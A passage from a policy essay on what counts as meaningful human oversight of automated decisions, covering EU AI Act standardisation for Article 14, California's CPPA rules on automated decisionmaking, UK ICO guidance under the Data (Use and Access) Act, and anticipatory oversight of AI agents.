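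They want lawmakers to define requirements precisely before anyone writes a standard, and an independent board to check that the lawmakers have done so. They also want free access to harmonised standards and a stronger role for civil society, including the right to chair technical committees.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) raises similar concerns on behalf of workers. In slides from a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), it gives performance management and workforce allocation as examples of the limits of standardisation, because unions and employers negotiate such matters. ETUC can submit formal opinions on standards, but describes this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth". The 34 national bodies cast the votes, and ETUC doesn't have an expert in each of them.

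Both organisations still take part. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC has also contributed to the drafts on risk management and bias. The EU helps fund all their standards work, with annual grants averaging €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC.

The Commission responds that democratic institutions keep the final say. It assesses each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. Anyone can also comment during the public enquiry. These safeguards work against a standard that plainly contradicts the Act, but they are weaker against one that adopts the least demanding reasonable reading of a vague phrase, because an objector would have to show that the Act required more.

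A ban like the one ANEC and BEUC propose would be hard to apply to Article 14, which raises both mostly technical questions, such as how an override button should work, and questions about rights, such as how much discrimination may remain after human review. The draft's clause on residual risk could easily involve both. If the standard left out the questions about rights and no one else answered them, each vendor would decide for itself, which would be even less democratic than settling them in the standard.

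Galvagna suggested that the Commission write "common specifications" on rights where standards fall short. This seems the best division of labour, since engineers could decide the functions while a public authority took responsibility for the limits. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Under the Commission's checklist, the recruiter's caseload is poorly suited to a product standard, and the unions would rather negotiate it with employers. That could work well in a company with a strong union. Elsewhere the employer would probably set the caseload alone, unless the Commission's promised guidelines on Article 26 address it.

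### Checklists and experiments

However good the final standard is, someone has to check whether a product and its overseers meet it. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick: the overseer has learned about automation bias, she has had adequate training on the system's limits, and there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, and small companies can manage it. But the benefits office could truthfully tick all three boxes while its caseworker added more errors than she removed. A longer list wouldn't necessarily help, because auditors could add items about skills, shift lengths and screen layouts without finding out whether she catches mistakes.

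An experiment directly measures how well people oversee an AI system. Overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they spot bad outputs, step in when necessary and make the right corrections. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score.

It is easy to underestimate how much work such a test takes. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether a new screen would help the caseworker catch half of the software's errors instead of a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs about 135 errors with each screen. Since only 5% of the software's decisions are wrong, the caseworker would have to review 2,700 files per screen, or 5,400 in total, which would take more than 22 working days at her current pace. Detecting an improvement half as large would take roughly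 four times as many files. The office would also need to test several caseworkers, because one person's results are weak evidence of how her colleagues would perform.

The office could plant extra errors. If 30% of the files were wrong, as in the mammography experiment, 900 files would be enough. But someone who finds mistakes in nearly a third of the files is likely to be more alert than usual, so the test could make oversight look better than it is.

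Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after the software or staff changes. Some goals also lack a correct answer to test against. A system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so two honest testers could disagree about whether a recruiter corrected an unfair rejection.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That trigger would fail in the benefits office, where the checklist result would be clear but wrong. It would be safer to decide in advance which uses are serious enough to need an experiment, and to require one elsewhere if appeals or audits reveal many errors that overseers missed.

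Providers could run the expensive tests before selling a system, since they can spread the cost over many customers. Deployers could then plant a few known errors to check whether their own staff do about as well as the people in the provider's tests. Without that check, a provider's test with rested volunteers would be weak evidence of how a recruiter performs at the end of her shift.

Despite these difficulties, Langer and colleagues still want standards. They warn that without concrete, testable ones, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. Small firms would struggle to work out what the law means, because they can't afford a compliance department.

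### After the enquiry

The German enquiry on prEN 18229-3 closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. It is not clear how the national bodies voted.

Approval is not guaranteed. Another JTC 21 draft, on quality management, failed its enquiry in January 2026. Too few national members voted for it, their share of the population-weighted vote was too small, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it and sent it to a formal vote later that year, so a draft can still proceed after a failed enquiry, but with a delay.

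Once the national bodies approve the oversight standard, the Commission still has to assess it and cite it in the Official Journal. The duties for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards. Vendors could follow that guidance, but it wouldn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does.

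## California: the dispute over what counts as human involvement

Involving a person in automated decisions can exempt a business from most of California's rules on them, but it doesn't exempt a company from the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the California rules, from 1 January 2027, businesses that use software to make important decisions about people must tell them so, explain the decision on request and sometimes let them opt out, but none of this applies if a person is sufficiently involved. Business groups, trade unions and campaigners spent about two years arguing over what "sufficiently" should mean.

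State privacy law required the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write rules on people's rights to get information about "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT) and to opt out of it. The agency had to write its own definition of ADMT, which changed with each draft.

### What a business avoids

The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to "significant decisions", meaning those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work, pay or healthcare. Hiring, promotion and dismissal all count, and the "consumers" whom the rules protect include job applicants and employees. Government bodies and many non-profits are exempt. A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must:

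- give people a notice beforehand that explains the purpose of the software, how it works and what rights they have;
- explain, if someone asks, how the software processed their data and how the business used the result;
- let people opt out, with some exceptions;
- assess the risks to privacy before it starts.

The right to opt out has exceptions. A business can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse a job applicant's opt-out if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Most job applicants would therefore get a notice and an explanation but could not avoid the software.

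### From "facilitate" to "replace"

A December 2023 draft, reproduced by the software vendor Syrenis, covered technology used to "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decisionmaking". The last phrase could cover almost any software that a person consults.

By October 2024 the CPPA had added a qualifier in its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), which covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that a person used its output as "a key factor". The formal proposal that November, the *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), kept this wording and gave the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision.

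The proposal also explained when an ordinary spreadsheet would count. A company would be using ADMT if it used a spreadsheet to analyse data on its best managers, then looked for junior employees with the same characteristics and promoted them, because the analysis would replace human judgment. A manager who used a spreadsheet to add up scores that colleagues had given each employee would not be using ADMT, because the spreadsheet would only organise human evaluations.

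In spring 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace". Its original plan had met intense opposition from industry, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Mondaq's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* (2025). Comments on the revised draft closed on 2 June, and the board adopted it on 24 July without further substantive changes. IAPP's *CPPA Board Finalizes Long-Awaited ADMT, Risk Assessment Rules* reported that the vote was 5–0.

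Under the final text, software "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's part to count as human involvement, the reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
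3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business whose reviewer meets only two of the three conditions is still using ADMT, and it may have to describe the reviewer's role in its notice to applicants. The rules are therefore meant to cover decisions in which human involvement is only token.

The change of verb means that coverage under the final rule depends on what the reviewer knows, does and may change. Under the 2024 proposal, it depended on how much the output influenced the decision, much as in the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. A careful loan officer who nearly always follows a score would have been covered by the proposal but is probably exempt under the final rule.

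### What business groups wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members account for about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, objected to the 2024 proposal in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025). It argued that the agency had authority over privacy but was trying to regulate AI in general, including matters the legislature had considered and rejected. It also said the agency had "drastically" underestimated the costs.

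CalChamber's main argument about the definition was that a decision a human is able to overturn is "by definition" not automated, for which it cited the Cambridge Dictionary. It also argued that software that only supports a decision doesn't make one, giving the example of a program that checks benefit applications for missing parts so that a case manager can ask for them.

The completeness check is a good example, since few people would want a formal notice about one. The argument from the dictionary goes much too far, though. If the ability to overturn a decision were enough, an employer could send rejections automatically overnight and escape the rules because a manager could withdraw them in the morning. CalChamber saw the proposal's appeal procedure as a concession that such decisions weren't automated. But a right of appeal only helps people who use it, and when nobody appeals, the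 software has made the decision alone.

*Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance* (2025), by the Washington think tank TechFreedom, also called the definition overly broad. Another submission published by the CPPA objected that people have relied on the output of technology for decades, and gave the example of a business that consults a review website before choosing a plumber. This was a fair criticism of the 2024 wording, because contracting opportunities count as significant decisions and a business that relied mainly on the website's ranking might have owed the plumber a notice.

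Business groups mostly welcomed the narrower draft in May, but some wanted further changes. Several commenters found the second condition too vague, arguing that what counts as "relevant" information is subjective and could be endless. They asked the agency to require review of "necessary" information instead. They also proposed that the rule focus on whether reviewers are equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without requiring them to review every output.

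### What unions and campaigners feared

Forty-one organisations signed EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025), which responded to the same draft. They included the state's labour federation, nurses', teachers' and screenwriters' unions, the Teamsters and digital rights groups. The coalition said the agency had adopted none of the coalition's January recommendations and had given way to business in each new version.

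The coalition's central objection was that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that its software doesn't replace human judgment. It thought "even a modicum of human involvement" would be enough for an employer to do this. That employer wouldn't have to tell anyone it was using the software, so neither the workers nor the agency could challenge the decision.

The first part of this objection overstates how easy the exception is, because a glance at a score doesn't meet the three conditions. The second part is much stronger, because the employer is the first to judge whether its own reviewer meets them. If it judges wrongly, the people who could complain don't receive the notice that would have alerted them. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam knew that they had lost their accounts and that Uber used software to detect fraud, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't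 know how the employer chose or whether software was involved.

The coalition also reported that the agency's staff estimated only 10% of the firms covered by the privacy law would be subject to the ADMT rules after the changes. Those changes included a narrower definition of a significant decision, so the figure doesn't show how many firms were excluded because of the new verb alone.

Other critics focused on the quality of the review. The Greenlining Institute's *Greenlining Comment to the CPPA Re Rulemaking* (2025) suggested that the agency was "prioritizing industry motives over reasonable consumer protections". Some commenters said businesses had avoided New York City's law on hiring algorithms by adding minimal human involvement. Others wanted the definition to address automation bias.

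### What the agency answered

The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the change. The agency had decided to focus "at this time" on a higher-risk use of the technology, to make the rules simpler for businesses and to bring them closer to those of other jurisdictions, and said it might revisit the definition later. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* answers the comments on the May draft.

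| Change requested | Who wanted it | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the opt-out to significant decisions made "without human involvement" | CalChamber | Adopted the phrase, but with three conditions for what counts as involvement |
| Cover only fully automated systems | A critic of the May draft | Refused, because the law isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions |
| Replace "relevant" information with "necessary" information | Several critics who found the test vague | Refused, but said reviewers need not study "all" information |
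| Cover software that assists a decision, or on which people rely heavily | Critics of the narrower definition | Refused, to focus on uses without human involvement |
| Require reviewers to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time" | Critics concerned about automation bias | Refused as unnecessary, because analysing an output already includes taking the time it needs |

CalChamber got the phrase it wanted but not the interpretation, because a reviewer must do more than have the power to overturn a decision. The last answer in the table is the most useful to workers, who can cite it as an official statement that a reviewer without the time to analyse an output doesn't meet the test. But that answer is in an appendix of several hundred replies, and an employer who reads only the regulation would find no mention of time.

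The agency told the coalition that the definition sets "a clear performance-based standard" and that a business can't exempt itself by self-certifying, because doing so would violate the law. Under this standard, the outcome depends on what the reviewer does, whatever the employer claims. The agency's answer is legally correct, but it doesn't explain how the agency would find out about a violation, which was the coalition's main concern.

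The agency's reply on automation bias is weaker still. It pointed to existing anti-discrimination laws and to the risk assessments businesses must carry out. But a reviewer can defer to software that is wrong without being discriminatory, such as software that misreads employment dates. And an employer that believes its reviewer meets the test doesn't have to assess the risks of ADMT, although it may need a risk assessment for another reason, such as handling sensitive data.

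The statement of reasons also describes the target as use of the technology "without any human involvement". This is looser than the regulation, under which some human involvement may still not be enough. Only the regulation is binding, but a company defending a superficial review would probably quote the statement.

The estimated cost of the rules fell as their scope narrowed. Citizen Portal's summary of the July meeting, *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment*, reports that staff estimated direct compliance costs of about $4.8 billion over ten years, down from more than $10 billion. Both figures include cybersecurity audits, which the agency had also made easier, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the new definition of ADMT.

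### One minute for each applicant

Suppose a manager receives 120 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and she spends a minute on each before choosing ten people to interview. She is free to depart from the ranking.

To meet the first condition, she must know what the ranking measures. For instance, she should know whether the gap between 10th and 11th place is large enough to mean anything. An investigator could check this by looking at her training and asking her to explain a few results.

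The second condition is harder to meet. If her screen shows only a name and a rank, she fails it, because the application is relevant and she hasn't looked at it. If she opens each application, she may pass. A minute is long enough to see that someone lacks a required nursing licence, but hardly long enough to compare two nurses who each have 15 years of experience. The agency's answer about necessary time suggests that her review could be adequate for the applicant without a licence but inadequate for the two experienced nurses.

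She seems to meet the third condition, since she is free to depart from the ranking. But if her boss always restored the original order, an investigator might disagree.

She must also review the whole list. If she stops after the top 30 because she has found ten good candidates, nobody has reviewed the other 90, and the software has in effect rejected them by itself. Businesses asked the agency to drop the review of individual results and it refused, which supports this reading. An employer could easily overlook the problem, because people who read rankings tend to start at the top.

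The test can therefore identify a reviewer without training, a screen without the relevant information, a veto that can't be used in practice, and applicants whom nobody considered. It can't show whether the manager ever disagrees with the software. One manager might approve the ranking unchanged because she has thought about each applicant and agrees, and another because he wants to finish quickly, but both could have opened the same files for the same length of time.

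The EU guidelines of 2018 come closer to dealing with this, because they exclude employees who routinely apply the machine's output from what counts as human involvement. California's definition has no such exclusion. The agency could argue that someone who never departs from a ranking isn't really analysing it, but it would have to infer this from the circumstances.

Records of a manager's choices would help show whether she is paying attention, if there were enough of them. Suppose a careful manager disagrees with the software about one applicant in 50. She would have about a 9% chance of finding nothing to change among 120 applicants, so a single unchanged ranking proves little. Over five such vacancies, with 600 applicants in total, that chance would fall below one in 100,000. An employer with a year of unchanged rankings would have to show either that its software is exceptionally good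 or that its managers are paying attention. But the definition doesn't require an employer to record when managers change a ranking, or to look at the results.

The definition also does not cover the order in which the reviewer sees information. She reads each application already knowing its rank, which may affect what she notices. California could easily have followed the Dutch authority and encouraged employers to have reviewers decide some cases before seeing the rank.

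The cost of avoiding the rules depends on how long each human review must take. A company with 100,000 applications a year would need about 1,670 hours to review them at one minute each, which is less than one full-time job. At five minutes each, it would need about four full-time reviewers. If one minute is enough, almost any large employer can afford to avoid the rules, and its lawyers will tell it that it can. The National Law Review already advises businesses that they can use these technologies and avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if there is enough human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* similarly describes the definition as excluding decisions with human involvement.

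Under the November 2024 wording, the manager's employer would probably have had to give every applicant a notice, because the ranking is a key factor in her choice however long she spends on it. But that wording gave employers no reason to review applications properly. The agency could have combined the two versions by requiring a notice whenever a score or ranking is a key factor, and using the human-involvement test only to decide who can opt out. Businesses would have objected to the extra notices, but applicants would have known enough to question whether the review was real.

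### Before January 2027

California's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) confirmed that the duties on notice, access and opt-outs would begin on 1 January 2027.

The definition began to matter a year earlier, because the duty to assess risks took effect on 1 January 2026. Before using a ranking tool introduced in the summer of 2026, an employer had to decide whether its managers' review would count as human involvement and, if it wouldn't, complete a risk assessment. Businesses that were using such tools before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete one.

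The agency actively enforces the privacy law. In September 2025 its board approved a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply, and staff reported hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress, according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). The settlement wasn't about automated decisions.

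By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many risk assessments they conducted in 2026 and 2027, including how many were for ADMT used in significant decisions. An employer that considers its one-minute reviews sufficient human involvement will have none to report in that category. The agency can audit companies and investigate complaints, but the reported numbers will not help it identify that employer.

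## The United Kingdom: guidance on meaningful human involvement

In Britain, as in California, a business can avoid a set of duties if a person is sufficiently involved in its decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the GDPR in British law. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

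Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it told anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or don't involve a person meaningfully. They could use this power to rule that quick approvals are enough, or that they aren't. The *Data Protection Act 2018* now contains the same test for decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies, and gives ministers the same power over it.

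### What changed in February 2026

The old law, like the EU's, banned solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception such as explicit consent applied. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have not needed an exception for most such decisions. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

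*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards, which include rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A job applicant therefore has a clearer right to information than before, but has lost the general right not to have software decide alone.

Organisations still need explicit consent or a substantial public interest, among other conditions, before software alone can make a significant decision using sensitive data such as health records. They also can't justify an automated decision by citing a public-interest purpose that the Act approves in advance.

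A person can become involved before or after a decision is made, and the legal effect differs. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that the law can also require such review. If a recruiter properly reviews an application before rejecting it, the safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply. If software rejects the applicant first, she can ask for a person to intervene.

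Huq points out that the safeguards no longer apply once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Public officials must still take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide, under an older duty named after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. Private employers generally have no equivalent duty to job applicants.

### The Information Commissioner's test

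The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
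- consider the relevant information behind the decision.

The person must do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody reviews the decisions outside the sample. Under the draft, rejections would still count as automated even if someone audited them afterwards.

Human involvement may also not be meaningful if it comes too early or too late. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and staff look at the case only if the customer challenges the result. This isn't meaningful involvement because the decision has already taken effect. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count either. But if a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO regards the human as having made the decision and the software as only applying it.

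The ICO's example of adequate involvement is less demanding than its list. In the example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful without explaining what the manager checked. The Dutch data protection authority used a similar example but added a dental appointment that explained why the worker was late. If the manager in the ICO's example only confirmed that the system had recorded the right times, they would miss an explanation like this.

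The last item on the ICO's list has the same weakness. It covers the data "on which the decision was based", whereas under the EU's 2018 guidelines a reviewer should consider all the relevant data. The appointment is relevant, but the clocking-in system has no record of it. The ICO describes its list as non-exhaustive, so it could still expect a manager to ask about the appointment.

The draft sets no minimum review time and no expected rate of disagreement. But it tells organisations to record how the person was involved, which California's definition doesn't require. An investigator could use those records to find, for example, a manager who approved 300 rejections in ten minutes.

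The ICO had considered more detailed guidance, according to its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). This option would have set out the stages of automation, specified which of them involve a person meaningfully, and included a wider review of technical measures. The ICO expected it to inspire the most public confidence, but rejected it as slow, expensive and potentially hard for small organisations to follow. It left open the possibility of adding detail in a later code of practice.

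### What employers were doing

The ICO published a study of recruitment on the same day as the draft. More than 30 employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, and most thought their software only supported human decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, reports that the evidence suggested the software did more than that.

The employers typically required hiring managers to look at applicants' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. They argued that this made the process human. But they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring applicants at all.

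In the ICO's case study, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, so they were solely automated. The successful candidate may have had a full human review.

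Under the ICO's approach, the recruiter who spends a few seconds on each CV and approves every rejection is not meaningfully involved. This is the clearest official answer so far to her case. The consequence is milder than under the EU rule. Her employer can either keep the process, if it has a lawful basis and provides the safeguards, or give every candidate a meaningful review.

Because the employers volunteered, the study can't show how common the problem is across the economy. Volunteers might be more careful than other employers, which would make the finding more worrying, but they might also have joined because they used these tools heavily. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

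The figures in the impact assessment look more reassuring, but they cover AI of every kind and rely on organisations' own descriptions of their checks, which the recruitment study gives good reason to distrust. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight.

The same problem affects the estimate of how many businesses automate decisions. Only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported doing so in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones. The ICO suggests the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But if most of the employers in its own study were wrong to call their software "decision support", the survey probably missed many businesses like them.

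### Objections to the draft

The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May (ICO, 2026). EPIC (2026), the American privacy group that also criticised California's rules, objected that the guidance covers "an extremely narrow area". It feared a "massive loophole" for people who act solely on the software's conclusion, because a human could press a button while the software made all the meaningful decisions.

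This goes too far as a reading of the draft, because the ICO classes that kind of button-pressing as solely automated. It is more persuasive as a prediction of what employers will do, because most employers in the recruitment study had misclassified their own decisions and, as in California, applicants may not know enough to complain.

EPIC also thought the ICO had underestimated the burden of challenging a decision. People have to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, sometimes without housing or food. A successful challenge may also come too late if an employer has already given the job to someone else. This objection applies to the Act as much as to the guidance, because the Act relies on people challenging decisions after software has made them.

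Several British groups had opposed that approach before it became law. When the government introduced the bill in October 2024, Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, warned that the bill would give organisations more power to automate life-changing decisions in policing, welfare and immigration. Public Law Project, a legal charity that keeps a register of algorithms used in government, also opposed weakening the old restriction. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked ministers to rethink parts of an earlier data bill that would have relaxed the restriction in a similar way. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later told a parliamentary committee that the Act had helped to destroy protections against automated decisions.

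Companies can now lawfully make most decisions without involving a person, so a better definition of "meaningful" would not satisfy these groups. A strict definition would bring more decisions under the safeguards, but it would not restore the right to have a person decide in the first place.

Businesses worried instead about compliance. The technology trade association techUK welcomed the legislation, which gives its members more freedom to automate. But the impact assessment reports that 34% of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a leading barrier to adopting AI, and participants in an ICO roundtable on recruitment wanted clear guidance on what counts as meaningful. The red, amber and green example helps, but an employer that spends one or two minutes on each red candidate still can't be sure whether that counts as meaningful involvement.

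The ICO had not published its final guidance by mid-November 2026. Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the next steps. The March draft is therefore the best available account of the regulator's view, and it's too early to say whether the objections have had any effect.

A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow the guidance, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn.

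### A reviewer who can disagree with the machine

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, asked for stronger rules in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report followed an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Witnesses described, among other things, AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A manager who reviews only the data behind such a flag, as the manager in the ICO's lateness example does, could easily fail to notice that it is unjustified.

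The committee wanted Parliament to strengthen the UK GDPR and make the safeguards clearer. It also concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough for meaningful involvement. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee argued that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Independence here means independence from the machine, so a recruiter could be independent while working for the company that is hiring.

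This is stricter than the ICO's draft in one respect, because the ICO's five criteria don't cover the order in which a reviewer sees the information. A manager can have authority, training and all the data but still be influenced by a red label she saw before she read anything. The Dutch authority suggests that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's answer, which would help.

Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser at the government department responsible for digital policy, but wrote in a personal capacity. He proposes three tests for human involvement:

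- Controllability: control depends on the whole arrangement around the reviewer, including the information she receives, the time she has, and whether she can technically intervene.
- Authority: she needs real permission and practical power to act on her own judgment.
- Contestability: the person affected needs to know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge it, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge.

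Crick argues that if any of these is missing, a human in the loop can hide the fact that the organisation has handed the decision to the machine. The third test adds the most to the ICO's criteria, which concern only the reviewer. It also combines what industry and campaigners had asked for separately during the negotiations on the EU AI Act: control inside the organisation and rights for the people outside it.

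The government had two months to answer the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments, and that the organisation has joined others in writing to the prime minister.

### One vacancy under three tests

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 200 applications for a trainee manager's job. Software scores each applicant's written answers and marks 100 of them red. The chain could handle the red applications in three ways:

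- Glance: a manager looks at each name and colour for a few seconds, then rejects everyone.
- Review: a trained manager sees the colour, spends two minutes on each applicant's answers and CV, and moves three people to the next round. The others receive a standard rejection that doesn't mention the score.
- Automation: the software rejects all 100 by itself. Each email explains that software made the decision and why, and tells the applicant how to respond and get a person to reconsider.

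| | ICO: is a person meaningfully involved? | Joint Committee: is the reviewer informed and independent? | Crick: does it pass all three tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | No | No | No, the manager has no real control and applicants can't easily challenge the result |
| Review | Probably yes | Informed, but perhaps not independent | No, it fails on contestability |
| Automation | No, but the safeguards can make it lawful | There is no reviewer unless an applicant asks for one | No, applicants can contest the result but nobody controls it beforehand |

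The tests differ most on the second arrangement. It closely resembles an example the ICO accepts, in which a recruiter goes through all the scores, answers and CVs before deciding. It may not pass the Joint Committee's test, because the manager knew the colour before she started reading. Her three changes are some evidence that she thinks for herself, but they don't show how many of the other 97 she would have rejected without the label.

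The same arrangement fails Crick's test for a reason unrelated to the manager. The rejected applicants don't know that software marked them red, so they can't point out that it misread an answer. British law contributes to this because the manager's careful review releases the chain from its duty to provide the safeguards. As a result, an applicant rejected without any human review is entitled to more information about the decision than one whose application a manager read for two minutes.

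The chain could easily fix most of this. It could hide the colour until the manager has made a provisional choice, mention the score in the rejection email, and give applicants an address for complaints. Spending two minutes on each of the 200 applications would take less than seven hours. But the ICO's draft doesn't require an employer to hide the score, and once the review counts as meaningful, the safeguards no longer require the employer to offer a way to contest the result.

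The third arrangement gives applicants better formal rights, but they have to use them quickly. If ten of the 100 ask for a person to reconsider, nobody looks at the other 90. The chain may also have filled the job by the time someone reads the ten applicants' answers.

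## AI agents: oversight when no one can check every step

The supermarket manager makes one decision for each applicant, so she knows how many she has to make. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching websites, sending messages and making payments, and it chooses many of the steps itself, so the decisions are harder to count.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a three-day work trip to Lisbon for herself and a colleague, for at most €1,500. The agent takes 200 steps in a few minutes. It compares flights, fills in forms, buys tickets, reserves a hotel, finds a cheaper one and cancels the first. If she spent ten seconds approving each step, she would need more than half an hour and might as well book the trip herself. Most of her approvals would also be pointless, because most steps are as minor as opening a hotel's website and only a few, such as buying a non-refundable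 ticket, matter much.

Checking nothing is risky too. Even if the agent had a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and its errors were independent, it would have about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake on the trip.

Most legal tests of human involvement assume a single decision that someone can review. The ICO, for instance, wants a person to review every decision, but if an agent takes 200 steps, that requirement doesn't specify which of them count as decisions.

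### Setting limits before the agent acts

Some harm only shows up across many steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux imagine the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her professional email. It handles dozens of messages an hour and declines some meetings. Each refusal makes sense by itself, but over a week most of them affect students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this if she saw it. But if she approved every message, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, and a weekly review would come after the students had missed their meetings.

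The four researchers conclude that the person overseeing an agent must exercise some of her control before it starts work, which they call anticipatory oversight. She sets limits that determine when the agent must call her, and she can still step in while it is working.

They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising machines, in which a person plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to sustain when the machine is an agent, so the person does more of the work beforehand, by planning and teaching, and afterwards, by learning from the result. Managers delegate to employees similarly, but a manager can ask an employee whether she understands why something matters and correct a misunderstanding. A conversation with an agent may not reliably change how it behaves, so the person has to put more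 in writing.

The researchers call the result a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which for the Lisbon trip might be:

- purposes: get both travellers to the conference on time, even if a later flight is cheaper;
- boundaries: spend no more than €1,500, and give passport details only to the airline;
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle: the colleague uses a wheelchair;
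- triggers for asking a person: no suitable flight arrives before the conference starts.

A fixed list of rules wouldn't be enough, because reasons have exceptions. The head of the research group may be happy for the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, but not one from a journalist who is a long-standing collaborator. She can't foresee every such case, so she writes the agenda, inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. During inspection, she can also notice things she wanted but never wrote down, such as time for her students.

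This extends the Delft philosophers' "tracking" condition, under which a system must respond to people's relevant reasons. A self-driving car can brake whenever it should and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an agent can handle each email sensibly but fail to account for its user's wider commitments.

### Three design requirements and Article 14

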